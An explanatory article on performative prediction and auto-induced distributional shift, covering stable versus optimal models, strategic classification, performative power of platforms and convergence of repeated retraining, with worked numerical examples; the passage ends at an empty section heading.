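# Performative Prediction and Auto-Induced Distributional Shift: Learning Systems That Change Their Own Data

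## How a deployed model changes the data it learns from

Performative prediction is prediction that changes what it predicts. For example, a bank may use a model to estimate each loan applicant's risk of default and charge riskier applicants a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes their loans harder to repay, so some applicants default who would otherwise have repaid. The bank then trains its next model on those defaults. This loop is the first example in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which gave the subject its name and most of its mathematics. Auto-induced distributional shift is a related term for any change in a learner's input data caused by its own outputs, whether the learner is a credit model, a video recommender or a chatbot.

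As an invented example, suppose that 7% of a certain kind of applicant default at the ordinary interest rate, and that the bank's surcharge adds three percentage points of default for every ten points of predicted risk. The first model, fitted to old records, predicts 7%. The bank sets the surcharge accordingly, and 9.1% default. The second model, fitted to those results, predicts 9.1%, so the surcharge rises and 9.7% default. The next round gives 9.9%, and later rounds approach 10%, where the process settles because a prediction of 10% produces a default rate of exactly 10%. Checking that last model against the bank's records would reveal no error, even though the surcharge causes three of every ten defaults.

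Here, a model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. It takes the features x of a case (an applicant's income, debts and past payments) and returns a prediction of the outcome y (default or repayment). A loss function scores the prediction against the actual outcome. The squared loss, for example, is the square of the difference between them, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and large errors score much higher than small ones. A data distribution D specifies how often each combination of features and outcome occurs. Training searches for the parameters with the lowest expected loss, which is the average loss over cases drawn from D.

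Ordinary learning theory assumes that cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Independence means that, given the distribution D, one applicant's record carries no information about another's. Identical distribution means that every case comes from the same D, including those the model sees after deployment. Under these assumptions, the bank can expect a model that did well on a large sample of past applicants to do about as well on future ones. In the lending loop, the cases are not identically distributed because deploying the model changes D.

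Practitioners usually respond to distribution shift by retraining, which means repeatedly fitting a new model to the data produced under the previous one. They do this for all kinds of shift, often without asking what caused it.

### The distribution map

Perdomo and colleagues replace the single distribution D with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of features and outcomes that results when the model with parameters θ is in use. Changing the bank's parameters changes its interest rates, and therefore who applies and who defaults. In the invented example, the whole map is one equation, in which the default rate equals 7% plus 0.3 times the predicted rate. If D(θ) is the same for every θ, the predictions are not performative and ordinary learning theory applies.

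With this notation, retraining in its exact form, repeated risk minimization, is

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the expected loss of θ on data from D(θₜ).

The rule fits the new model θₜ₊₁ to D(θₜ), the data produced by deploying the old model θₜ. It does not account for how deploying the new model will change the data to D(θₜ₊₁).

The map deliberately simplifies by treating deployment as the only cause of change. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that in this map the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. This is false for a bank, whose borrowers carry last year's debts into this year, and researchers have since built versions that account for the past. The bank also doesn't know the full map, because it sees D(θ) only for the models it has used. Perdomo and colleagues compare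 D(θ) to the result of an intervention in causal inference, in which one sets the parameters to θ, lets everything else respond, and observes the result. Data collected under one model are therefore not enough to determine what a different model would cause.

### Shifts that the model causes and shifts that come anyway

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on, and much of it is not caused by the model. If a recession follows the launch of the bank's system, defaults rise, as they would have under a human loan officer. The model's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The bank's records contain only what happened, so retraining fits the model's effect and outside changes together. To separate them, the bank has to vary the deployment, for example by keeping a random tenth of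 applicants on the old flat rate and comparing the results. Older research on concept drift studies data that change over time for any reason. Perdomo and colleagues consider only drift that the deployed model determines, which lets them state a clear objective that the general problem had lacked.

Whatever its cause, a shift can change who appears in the data or how they behave. In covariate shift, the mix of features changes, but people with the same features behave as before. For example, if applicants who are quoted a high rate go to another lender, a larger share of the bank's borrowers will have steady salaries, but each kind of applicant will repay as often as before. In concept shift, a narrower term than concept drift, the relation between features and outcome changes. For example, applicants may have the same incomes and credit histories as before, but more of them default because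 they owe more each month.

A single deployment can change both the features and their relationship to the outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a model that predicts pupils' success partly from the number of books at home. Families who find this out buy books, which changes the feature and makes it less predictive. Bank customers can do the same by altering their payment patterns, and the survey describes this as a harder problem than the effect of the interest rate on default. A model that predicts default separately for each rate the bank might charge could account for the interest rate's effect. There is no such simple fix when customers manipulate a feature, because the correlation that made it useful is gone.

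### Predictions that push towards themselves or away

The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes utterances such as "I apologize", which do something by being spoken. A performative prediction is self-fulfilling when it pushes the outcome towards itself, as in the bank's case. *Performative Prediction*, an earlier survey (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), gives the example of a video site. When the model predicts that a visitor will like a clip, the site displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Traffic forecasts tend to push the outcome the other way, which makes them self-negating. When a navigation service reports that a road is quiet, drivers switch to it and the road fills up.

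*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives simple formulas for two ways a published forecast can change an event's probability, drift and reversion. Let p be the probability if nobody publishes a forecast, and q the published forecast. Under drift, the probability moves towards the forecast and becomes αq + (1 − α)p, where α runs from 0 to 1 and measures the forecast's pull. If α is 0.3, a candidate with a 48% chance of winning has a 51.6% chance after a pollster announces 60%. Under reversion, a forecast near 0 or 1 moves the probability towards one half. The new probability is 0.5s + (1 − s)p, where s = 4(q − 0.5)² measures how extreme the forecast is. This can happen when a favourite's supporters read that she is nearly certain to win and stay at home. If her chance would be 90% without a forecast and a pollster publishes that figure, it drops to about 64%.

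### Can a published forecast still be right?

Economists asked how forecasts affect the outcomes they predict long before machine learning existed. Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in his 1928 thesis that economic theory and statistics alone could never make economic forecasting work. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he reasoned that any forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that changed the outcome. He thought the same problem applied to predictions about society in general.

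The vocabulary for predictions that change their own outcomes comes from the sociologist Robert Merton. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) tells a parable of a sound bank that fails in 1932 because enough depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent. By contrast, Merton notes, predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit. His definition is stricter than modern usage because it requires the belief to be false at the start. Modern usage also covers a credit model that starts with an accurate estimate and still pushes defaults up. Merton mentions but does not pursue the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so much that the prediction fails.

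Merton's point about evidence is the part of his account that best applies to retraining. The prophet can cite the actual course of events as proof that he was right all along. Merton's main case was race in the American labour movement. White unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they considered them natural strikebreakers. The excluded workers had few other jobs open to them and often did take strikers' places, which gave the unionists real observations to cite. Merton's evidence that exclusion came first is that Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries whose unions had begun to admit Black workers. A model trained on records made under its predecessor has the same problem. Every record may be accurate, and the model may still be wrong about what would happen under a different policy.

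Two replies to Morgenstern appeared in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices, while Herbert Simon studied elections, where voters may rally to the leader (the bandwagon effect) or to the candidate who is behind (the underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which change nothing because nobody hears them, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction can come true despite its own influence. All three scholars found that it can if the outcome depends continuously on the prediction.

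A published election poll can change the result it predicts. Suppose a candidate would get 59% of the vote if nobody published a poll, but each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50% lowers her share by half a point because some of her supporters don't bother to vote. A forecast below 50% has the reverse effect. If the pollster publishes 59%, she gets 54.5%. If the pollster corrects the forecast to 54.5%, she gets 56.75%. But if the pollster publishes 56%, she loses half of 6 points and gets 56%, so the forecast is correct.

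Whatever the numbers, at least one forecast will come true if the candidate's vote share depends continuously on the forecast. Let R(f) be the percentage of the vote she gets when the forecast is f. At a forecast of 0, the gap R(f) − f can't be negative, because she can't get less than 0% of the vote. At a forecast of 100, it can't be positive, because she can't get more than 100%. Since R is continuous, the gap is too, so it must equal zero at some forecast from 0 to 100. At that forecast R(f) = f, so the forecast comes true.

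This can be shown on a graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the actual result on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 100. Forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The voters' response is a curve that starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

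If voters' response to a forecast is discontinuous, there may be no forecast that comes true once published. Suppose voters notice only whether a poll puts a candidate at 50% or more. If it does, her supporters relax and she gets 45%. If it puts her below 50%, they rally and she gets 55%. On a graph of result against forecast, the response drops from 55% to 45% at a forecast of 50%, so it never meets the diagonal, where forecast and result are equal.

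The 1954 argument gives no method for finding a correct forecast, even where one exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that a statistically correct public prediction may fail to exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, supplies the missing method and removes the need for continuity by letting the forecaster randomise. In the headline election, the pollster could toss a coin and publish 49.9 on heads and 50 on tails. Over many such elections the forecasts average about 50, and so do the results, which split evenly between 55 and 45. This is a weaker sense of "right" than Simon's, because anyone who sorted the elections by the exact figure published would find a miss of about five points every time. The algorithms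 Perdomo applies guarantee accuracy only on checks that vary smoothly with the forecast. The advantage is that the forecaster doesn't need to know how people respond. The procedure makes forecasts in sequence, using an algorithm designed to stay accurate on average even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. It keeps every prediction rule it used and picks one at random for each new case. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases. Perdomo assumes that the forecast influences only outcomes, not features, which suits predicting heart disease from age and smoking history but not predictions about customers who rearrange their accounts.

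A forecast can be accurate in this sense and still be of little use. Take the drift formula with α = 1, so that the event's probability becomes whatever the forecaster announces. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly accurate, since the event then happens half the time. But the forecast is uninformative, and its expected squared loss of 0.25 is the highest possible, whereas announcing 0% or 100% would give a loss of zero. Perdomo proves that forecasts can pass every smooth test of accuracy and still have the highest possible loss when each is evaluated on the data it brings about. A model that best fits the data it induces (a performatively stable one) can thus be far from the model with the lowest loss after the data have shifted in response to it (the performatively optimal one).

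### Forecasts that ought to fail

People often make predictions in order to influence the outcome, and Perdomo calls this influence "a feature, not a bug". When a car's collision alarm predicts a crash and the driver brakes in time, the prediction turns out to be wrong because the alarm worked. Similarly, some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and spend extra resources on them. Kehrenberg and colleagues use this as an example of performative effects that an institution wants.

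Such systems are awkward to retrain. The alarm's log fills with cases in which the car approached the one ahead quickly and did not crash. If the log doesn't record the warnings or the braking, a new model trained on it would learn that approaching quickly is safe and would stop warning drivers. Some public services already have this kind of feedback loop. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, cite a system that predicts which HIV patients will drop out of care. Clinics contact those patients, and the effects of that contact enter the patient histories used to train the next model. Drawing on long experience with government projects, they argue that institutions should judge such a model by what its use achieves compared with their previous practice.

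The choice of loss function determines whether training can account for a prediction's effect on the outcome. Under squared loss, an alarm that warns and prevents a crash scores the same as one that stays silent before a crash, because each made one wrong prediction. The framework also allows a loss that depends on the outcome itself, such as a fixed penalty for every crash, and under that loss the alarm that warns scores better.

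## Two standards for a good model: stable under retraining, or best after the world reacts

In the lending example, retraining settled on a model that predicts a 10% default rate for a certain kind of applicant, and 10% of them do default. A model with a wrong forecast would have scored better by the bank's own measure, squared loss. A forecast p of an event with probability r has an expected squared loss of r(1 − r) + (r − p)². The first term comes from the event's own unpredictability, which is highest when r is one half, and the second comes from the forecast's error. The 10% model has no error, so its loss is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. If the model predicted 0%, the bank would add no surcharge, 7% of these applicants would default, and the loss would be 0.07. The forecast would be seven points off, but defaults would be rarer and therefore easier to predict, which would lower the loss by more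 than the error raised it.

Perdomo and colleagues call the 10% model performatively stable and the 0% model performatively optimal. Both definitions start from performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

Here ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of model θ on case z. The parameters θ appear twice because the model both makes the predictions and shapes the data. The decoupled risk separates these roles:

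DPR(θ, θ′) = the average of ℓ(z; θ′) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

This is the loss that model θ′ would have on data collected while model θ was in use, so PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ). The definitions are then:

- A model θₛ is performatively stable if, among all θ′, θₛ itself gives the lowest DPR(θₛ, θ′).
- A model θₒ is performatively optimal if, among all θ, θₒ gives the lowest DPR(θ, θ).

The test for stability compares models on fixed data, while the test for optimality lets the data change with the model. An optimal model therefore never has a higher performative risk than a stable one, and it can exist when no stable model does. In the headline election, no published forecast could come true, but a forecast of exactly 50% still has the lowest squared loss, missing by five points.

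A bank can check whether its model is stable using only records collected under that model. It fits the best model to those records and sees whether the new model does any better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data they produce provide no evidence against them. The same records are not enough to show that a model is optimal. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, that requires comparing it with every other model, each on the data it would produce.

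### A coin whose bias depends on the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the coin lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the feature's own influence on the coin and ε is the strength of the feedback from the forecast. The model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θX, so θ is the only parameter to choose.

Suppose that μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25. When X = 1, the forecast is 0.5 + θ and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.25θ. The case X = −1 is the mirror image and has the same expected loss. Putting these into the formula for squared loss gives

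PR(θ) = 0.25 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ² = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.5θ².

Someone who ignored the feedback would choose θ = μ = 0.2. The stable model's forecast equals the true probability, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε). The optimal model minimizes PR(θ), which gives θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

| Model | θ | Forecast when X = 1 | True probability | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores feedback | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
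| Stable | 0.267 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.17 |

The optimal model overstates the probability by ten points, which adds 0.01 to the loss. But its high forecast also raises the true probability from 0.767 to 0.8. This makes the coin more predictable and cuts the unavoidable part of the loss from 0.179 to 0.16.

Retraining would move the model away from the optimum. Someone who deployed the optimal model, collected data and fitted a new model would find that heads came up 80% of the time, and would lower θ from 0.4 to 0.3. Further rounds of retraining would lower θ to 0.267.

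If the feedback were negative, with ε = −0.25, the optimal model would understate the probability instead. It would forecast 0.633 when the true probability was 0.667, because a higher forecast would pull the coin's probability back towards one half. The three models in the table are the same only when ε = 0.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk into two parts. Suppose a firm is using a model φ and considers replacing it with θ. Then

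PR(θ) = DPR(φ, θ) + [DPR(θ, θ) − DPR(φ, θ)].

The first part is the new model's loss on current data, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The part in brackets is the change in that loss when deploying the model changes the data. Steering means lowering the loss through this change.

The two standards conflict in the coin example. If the stable model is in use, switching to the optimal one looks like a mistake on the data available beforehand, because it raises the loss from 0.179 to 0.197. A forecast of 0.9 is a poor fit to a coin that lands heads 76.7% of the time. The new forecast then changes the data, and that change lowers the loss by 0.027, to 0.17.

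Steering can help or harm the people whose outcomes are predicted. In the lending example, it helps applicants whose default rate is 7% at the ordinary interest rate, because the optimal model predicts 0% and they pay no surcharge. But if the surcharge has the same effect on applicants whose default rate would be 50% without it, the stable model predicts 71% and 71% of them default, while the optimal model predicts 87.5% and 76% default. The bank can lower its squared loss by moving each group's default rate towards 0% or 100%, whichever makes the group easier to predict, and this loss does not include the borrowers' interests.

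*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives a more extreme toy case. The outcome is random, with an average equal to the model's prediction and a spread that grows with that average. Every model is then stable, because its predictions are correct on average. The optimal model predicts zero for everyone, which removes the spread and makes every prediction exact. If the outcomes were exam marks, this model would cause every pupil to get zero.

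Optimality can still be a good standard, but only if the loss includes whatever the institution cares about, such as crashes for the collision alarm. If the loss counts only wrong predictions, the optimal model can be one that makes people's lives more predictable but worse.

### How far apart can the two models be?

Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model is close to every optimal one when the feedback is weak. The distance between their parameters is at most 2Lε/γ. The bound rests on three assumptions, one for each symbol:

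- The data respond smoothly to the model. The sensitivity ε is the most the distribution D(θ) can move per unit of change in θ. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- The loss is Lipschitz in the data, so that moving a case by one unit changes the loss by at most L.
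- The loss is strongly convex in θ. This means that it is bowl-shaped, with a curvature of at least γ everywhere.

The proof compares the stable and optimal models on the data that the stable model produces. Let d be the distance between them. The loss is γ-strongly convex and the stable model minimizes it on those data, so the optimal model's loss there is higher by at least (γ/2)d². Moving from those data to the optimal model's own data can lower its loss by at most Lεd. The optimal model's risk is no higher than the stable model's, so this reduction must be at least as large as the initial gap: (γ/2)d² ≤ Lεd, so d ≤ 2Lε/γ.

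For the coin, if θ runs from 0 to 0.5 so that every forecast is a valid probability, then L = 1 and γ = 2. The bound is 0.25, and the actual distance is 0.133.

The bound can also be too loose to be useful. Miller and colleagues construct a problem whose stable model has the highest performative risk of any model. In an invented example of this, a bus company chooses how many buses to run per hour, from 0 to 10. Passengers prefer frequent service, so revenue per bus is 0.75 times the number of buses. Running θ buses costs θ²/2, and the loss is cost minus revenue. With 10 buses, the company earns 75 and spends 50, for a profit of 25.

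Now the company retrains, treating revenue per bus as fixed. At 7.5 per bus, the best number of buses is also 7.5, so the company cuts service. Revenue per bus then falls to 5.6, so it cuts again, and the process ends with no buses and no profit. Zero buses is the only stable choice and also the worst. Here L = 10 and γ = 1, so the bound on the distance between the stable and optimal choices is 15 buses, which is more than the whole range of 10.

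This can happen even when feedback is weak. Let β be the smoothness of the loss, which measures how fast the loss's slope in θ changes as the data change. Retraining is guaranteed to converge when εβ/γ is below 1, but Miller and colleagues show that the performative risk can curve downward once εβ/γ exceeds one half. The ratio is 0.75 in the bus example, where retraining converges to the worst outcome.

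### Applicants who game the classifier

Strategic classification studies classifiers whose subjects change their features to get a better result. For example, loan applicants rearrange their finances after seeing the classifier a bank has deployed. Perdomo and colleagues show that strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction, in which the applicants' behaviour determines the distribution map. Each applicant starts with true features x and chooses new features x′ that maximise the benefit of a good score minus the cost of the change.

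The simulation starts from 18,357 records in a public credit dataset, and applicants can change three of the ten features. They want a low predicted risk of default, and the cost of a change is its squared size divided by 2ε. Their best response is to lower each changeable feature by ε times its weight in the model. If the bank gives open credit lines a weight of 0.8 and ε is 0.5, every applicant reduces that feature by 0.4 units. So ε measures how easy the classifier is to game, and it is also the sensitivity of the distribution map. Applicants change only their paperwork, so whether they default stays the same.

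Each standard corresponds to a different equilibrium in game theory. Stability corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best reply to the others' choices. A stable classifier is the bank's best reply to the applicants' current features, and those features are the applicants' best reply to the classifier. In *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*, Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024) describe the process as settling when neither the modeller nor the environment has an incentive to change.

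In a Stackelberg game, one player moves first, knowing that the other will react. Here the bank moves first, and its best strategy is to choose the classifier with the lowest loss after applicants have adapted. Perdomo and colleagues note that this Stackelberg equilibrium is the performative optimum. The bank can't do worse than it would with the stable classifier, since it could always choose that one.

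Cyffers and colleagues point out that a flexible enough classifier can adjust for gaming if good and bad applicants shift their features in the same way. Problems arise when the two groups shift differently. Cyffers and colleagues study the case in which people the classifier would accept keep their features the same, while those it would reject change theirs to imitate the accepted group.

The standard model of gaming also assumes that applicants are perfectly rational, know the classifier in full and all reason alike. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review criticisms of these assumptions. They produce abrupt jumps in behaviour that real populations often don't show, and if even a small fraction of people don't respond strategically, the model no longer has any stable classifiers.

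Under a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, the optimal rule also maximises social burden, the effort and money that qualified people must spend to be accepted. A bank that expects applicants to polish their records will raise its bar. Honest applicants then have to polish theirs too, so the bank's advantage from moving first comes partly at their expense.

### Searching for the optimum

Retraining can't be relied on to find the optimum because it doesn't account for how the next model will change the data. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, make this precise by splitting the slope of the performative risk into two terms. The first is the change in loss when the model changes and the data stay fixed, and the second is the change when the data shift and the model's predictions stay fixed.

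For the coin, the fixed-data term is 2(θ − μ − εθ) and the data-shift term is −2εθ. At the stable model, the fixed-data term is zero, so retraining leaves θ unchanged. The data-shift term is −0.133, so raising θ slightly would lower the risk. At θ = 0.4, the terms are 0.2 and −0.2, which cancel.

Any batch of recent data yields the fixed-data term. The data-shift term depends on how people would react to a model that nobody has deployed yet, which is a causal question. Performative gradient descent, the method of Izzo and colleagues, estimates the answer from past deployments:

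1. Deploy a few models in succession, updating each by ordinary gradient descent, and record a summary of the data under each one, such as the average of each feature.
2. Compare the changes in the summary with the changes in the parameters to estimate how the data respond.
3. Use this estimate to calculate the missing term, add it to the ordinary one, and take a step downhill.
4. Deploy the new model, collect data and repeat from step 2.

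The method requires knowing the general form of the distribution, for example that it is a mixture of bell curves whose centres move with θ. It also requires at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters, which is feasible for a credit score with ten weights but not for a large neural network.

Cyffers and colleagues use an estimator that needs a description of how deployment moves the data, such as "every rejected applicant's features shift by this much", but does not require the distribution to be known. In an example with normally distributed data, the noise in their estimate does not grow with the number of parameters, while the noise in the type of estimate that Izzo and colleagues use grows with the square of that number.

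Miller and colleagues use a two-stage method that estimates how people react before choosing a model. It assumes that each data point is the sum of a part that does not depend on the model and a shift proportional to the model's parameters. In the first stage, the bank deploys models with random parameters and uses regression to estimate the size of the shift. It then deploys a model with all parameters at zero to see the data without any shift. In the second stage, it can simulate the data for any model and pick the best one without further deployments.

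When the data have about as many dimensions as the model, the two-stage method needs a number of samples proportional to d/Δ to get within Δ of the lowest possible risk, where d is the number of parameters. Generic trial-and-error methods, which adjust the parameters slightly and measure the risk, need about d²/Δ². In the credit simulation, the two-stage method converged after a few thousand samples, while the trial-and-error method had not fully converged after a million. When gaming was mild, both found more accurate models than retraining did. The comparison favors the two-stage method because the simulated applicants shift their features exactly as the method assumes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite later work showing that more data can't remove the error caused by a wrong model of people's reactions, although such a model can still beat methods that assume nothing when data are scarce.

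Moving downhill on the performative risk can end at a local minimum that isn't the optimum. If the risk is convex, this can't happen. Miller and colleagues prove that it is convex when εβ/γ is at most one half and any model partway between two others produces data no harder to predict than a mixture of their data in the same proportions. For some kinds of shift, the risk is convex however strong the feedback. This is true of the proportional shift above when the loss is squared error on a shifting outcome. Cyffers and colleagues also get convexity without limiting the strength of the feedback in their gaming model, where deploying a more accurate classifier makes classification harder.

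If the risk is not convex, the bank has to explore. Each deployment reveals a whole data distribution, on which the bank can test every other model. A model's risk on the data it would produce if deployed differs from its risk on the observed data by at most Lε times the distance between that model and the deployed one. In the coin example, suppose only θ = 0.2 has ever been in use, with a risk of 0.19. On the resulting data, the model θ = 0 has a loss of 0.25. Its true performative risk could be lower by at most 1 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, so it is at least 0.20. That is above 0.19, so the bank can rule out θ = 0 without trying it. For this, the bank must know L and ε, or upper bounds on them, in advance.

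Old records are often a poor substitute for such experiments. One idea is to use past predictions as an extra input when learning how features and predictions together affect outcomes. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, this generally fails if the old model always gave the same continuous score to the same features. Two applicants with identical features then never received different scores, so nobody can separate the effect of the score from that of the features. The problem goes away if the old predictions included deliberate randomness or, under suitable conditions, if the model gave only a few distinct outputs, such as "high" and "low".

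### Measuring a firm's power to steer

A forecaster whom nobody hears has no way to steer, and its stable and optimal models coincide. A dominant platform has more choice. Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner turned this into a measure called performative power in 2022. It is the most that a firm could change its participants' data, on average, through any action available to it:

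P = the largest value, over all actions f, of the average over participants u of dist(z(u), z(u, f)).

Here z(u) is participant u's data under current conditions, z(u, f) is that data if the firm took action f, and dist is a chosen distance between the two. For a search engine, z might record whether the person clicks a given result, and the actions might be changes to the ranking. The definition covers what the firm could do, whether or not it has done it.

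Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken the difference between learning and steering to that between price takers and price makers in economics. In an example from Izzo and colleagues that can be read this way, a seller with no costs faces a price of 10 minus the quantity sold. A seller who treats the price as fixed keeps expanding as long as it is above zero. If she expands gradually, she settles at the stable quantity of 10 units, where she earns nothing. A seller who accounts for her effect on the price sells the optimal quantity of 5 units and earns 25. A firm with zero performative power can't gain by steering, so the best it can do is fit present conditions.

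In a simple model of a market, performative power behaves much as economists would expect of market power. A monopoly has the most, and firms have more when they can personalise predictions and less when participants have outside options. When two firms offer perfect substitutes, neither has any, which parallels the classic result that two sellers of identical goods compete their profits down to zero.

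One can estimate performative power without knowing the firm's objective or how its algorithms work. The effect of any single action available to the firm is a lower limit, because performative power is defined as the largest effect over all actions. Swapping the first two search results is a convenient action to test. Suppose 40% of users click the top result, and 25% click the same page when it appears second. The causal effect of position is then 15 percentage points, so performative power, with clicks as the data, is at least 0.15.

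This reasoning assumes that one user's clicks don't influence another's, because the experimenter treats some users and draws a conclusion about all of them. In a later version of their survey, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also require that the firm be able to change its ranking scores enough to swap neighbouring results.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) made this measurement on real search engines in *An engine not a camera*. They built a browser extension that randomly rearranges a participant's search results in the background and records the clicks. Each rearrangement imitates an update to the search algorithm. Because the extension assigns arrangements at random, differences in clicks between them show the effect of arrangement separately from the quality of the results. The analysis covers tens of thousands of clicks. The researchers did not need the search engine's cooperation,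 which matters for a regulator investigating an unwilling company.

The extension is called PowerMeter, and the case study is the European Commission's antitrust investigation of Google's comparison shopping service, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page *Soziale Grundlagen der Informatik*. The General Court of the European Union found that Google had given its own service better display and positioning on its results pages, while its ranking algorithms pushed rivals down. An estimate of how much position affects clicks helps determine how much traffic this treatment can redirect.

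The experiment measures immediate clicks by people who chose to install the extension, and they may search differently from everyone else. It also doesn't show what happens after months of altered rankings, when users may have learned to scroll further or switched to another service. Being able to switch would reduce the search engine's power, while habit could increase it.

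## When repeated retraining settles down

In the lending and coin examples, each round of retraining brings the model closer to a stable one. This doesn't happen in every problem, and the headline election has no stable model. Perdomo and colleagues showed that if the ratio ρ = εβ/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. Here ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model, β is the smoothness of the loss and γ is its curvature.

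### Sensitivity, smoothness and curvature

A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

Here W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, and ‖θ − θ′‖ is the straight-line distance between the two sets of parameters.

In the coin example, heads counts as 1 and tails as 0. If the forecaster raises θ from 0.2 to 0.3, the probability of heads when X = 1 rises from 0.75 to 0.775, so 0.025 of probability moves one unit, from tails to heads. When X = −1, the same amount moves from heads to tails. The earth mover's distance is therefore 0.025, a quarter of the change in θ, so ε = 0.25.

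The other two quantities describe the loss. Training looks for the θ at which the average slope of the loss is zero. When the data change, the slope changes too, and the best θ moves. Smoothness, β, is the most the slope can change when a case or the parameters change by one unit. Curvature, γ, is the least rate at which the slope steepens as θ moves away from the minimum. Higher curvature keeps the best θ from moving as far, just as a small tilt moves the lowest point of a steep bowl less than that of a shallow one. For the coin's squared loss, β and γ are both 2, so ρ = 0.25.

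A bank has some control over β and γ because it chooses its loss, but it can't choose how its customers react. Measuring its parameters in different units won't lower ρ either. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) works through a change of units that halves ε, halves the part of β that concerns the data, and divides γ by four, which leaves ρ unchanged.

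### Why the models converge

The proof takes two models, θ and θ′, and compares the models that retraining would produce from each, written G(θ) and G(θ′). Leaving aside any limits on the allowed parameters, it runs as follows:

1. Deploying θ instead of θ′ moves the data by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖.
2. G(θ′) is the best fit to the data from θ′, so the average slope of the loss there is zero. On the data from θ, the slope at the same point can differ from zero, but only by β times the movement of the data, which is at most βε‖θ − θ′‖.
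3. On the data from θ, the best fit is G(θ). Since the curvature is at least γ, the slope at G(θ′) must be at least γ times its distance from G(θ).
4. Putting these together, γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ βε‖θ − θ′‖. Dividing by γ gives ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖.

A round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most ρ. The shift in the data pushes the two retrained models apart, and the curvature of the loss limits how far. If ρ is below 1, each round brings the models closer together, so retraining is a contraction.

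A contraction has exactly one fixed point. There can't be two, because retraining would leave both unchanged and the distance between them would not shrink. One must exist because each retraining step is at most ρ times as long as the one before. If ρ is one half and the first step has length 1, for example, the steps add up to at most 2. The models therefore converge to a point, and retraining leaves that point unchanged.

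In the coin example, a forecaster who starts with θ = 0.2 sees heads 75% of the time when X = 1 and raises θ to 0.25. The next two rounds give 0.2625 and 0.2656, and the sequence approaches 0.2667. The gap to this limit falls from 0.067 to 0.017 to 0.004, shrinking to a quarter of its size each round, which is exactly the rate that ρ = 0.25 allows.

When predictions are self-negating, the models can converge by overshooting. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give the example of an app that predicts how long a trip will take. If it predicts a slow trip, fewer people drive and the trip is faster than it would have been. Suppose that rain would lengthen a 30-minute trip to 45 minutes, and that every minute the app predicts above 30 takes half a minute off the actual time. If the app predicts 45 minutes for rainy days, the trip takes 37.5. If it then predicts 37.5, the trip takes 41.25, and if it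 predicts 41.25, the trip takes about 39.4. The predictions alternate above and below 40 minutes, the prediction that would match the actual time, and the error halves with each round.

Convergence can be slow when ρ is close to 1. Retraining needs at most 5 rounds to reduce the distance from the stable model by a factor of 1,000 if ρ is 0.25, but it can need 66 if ρ is 0.9 and 688 if ρ is 0.99. Sixty-six rounds take about two months for a traffic app that retrains every night, and 66 years for a lender that has to wait a year to see who defaults.

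### What goes wrong without each assumption

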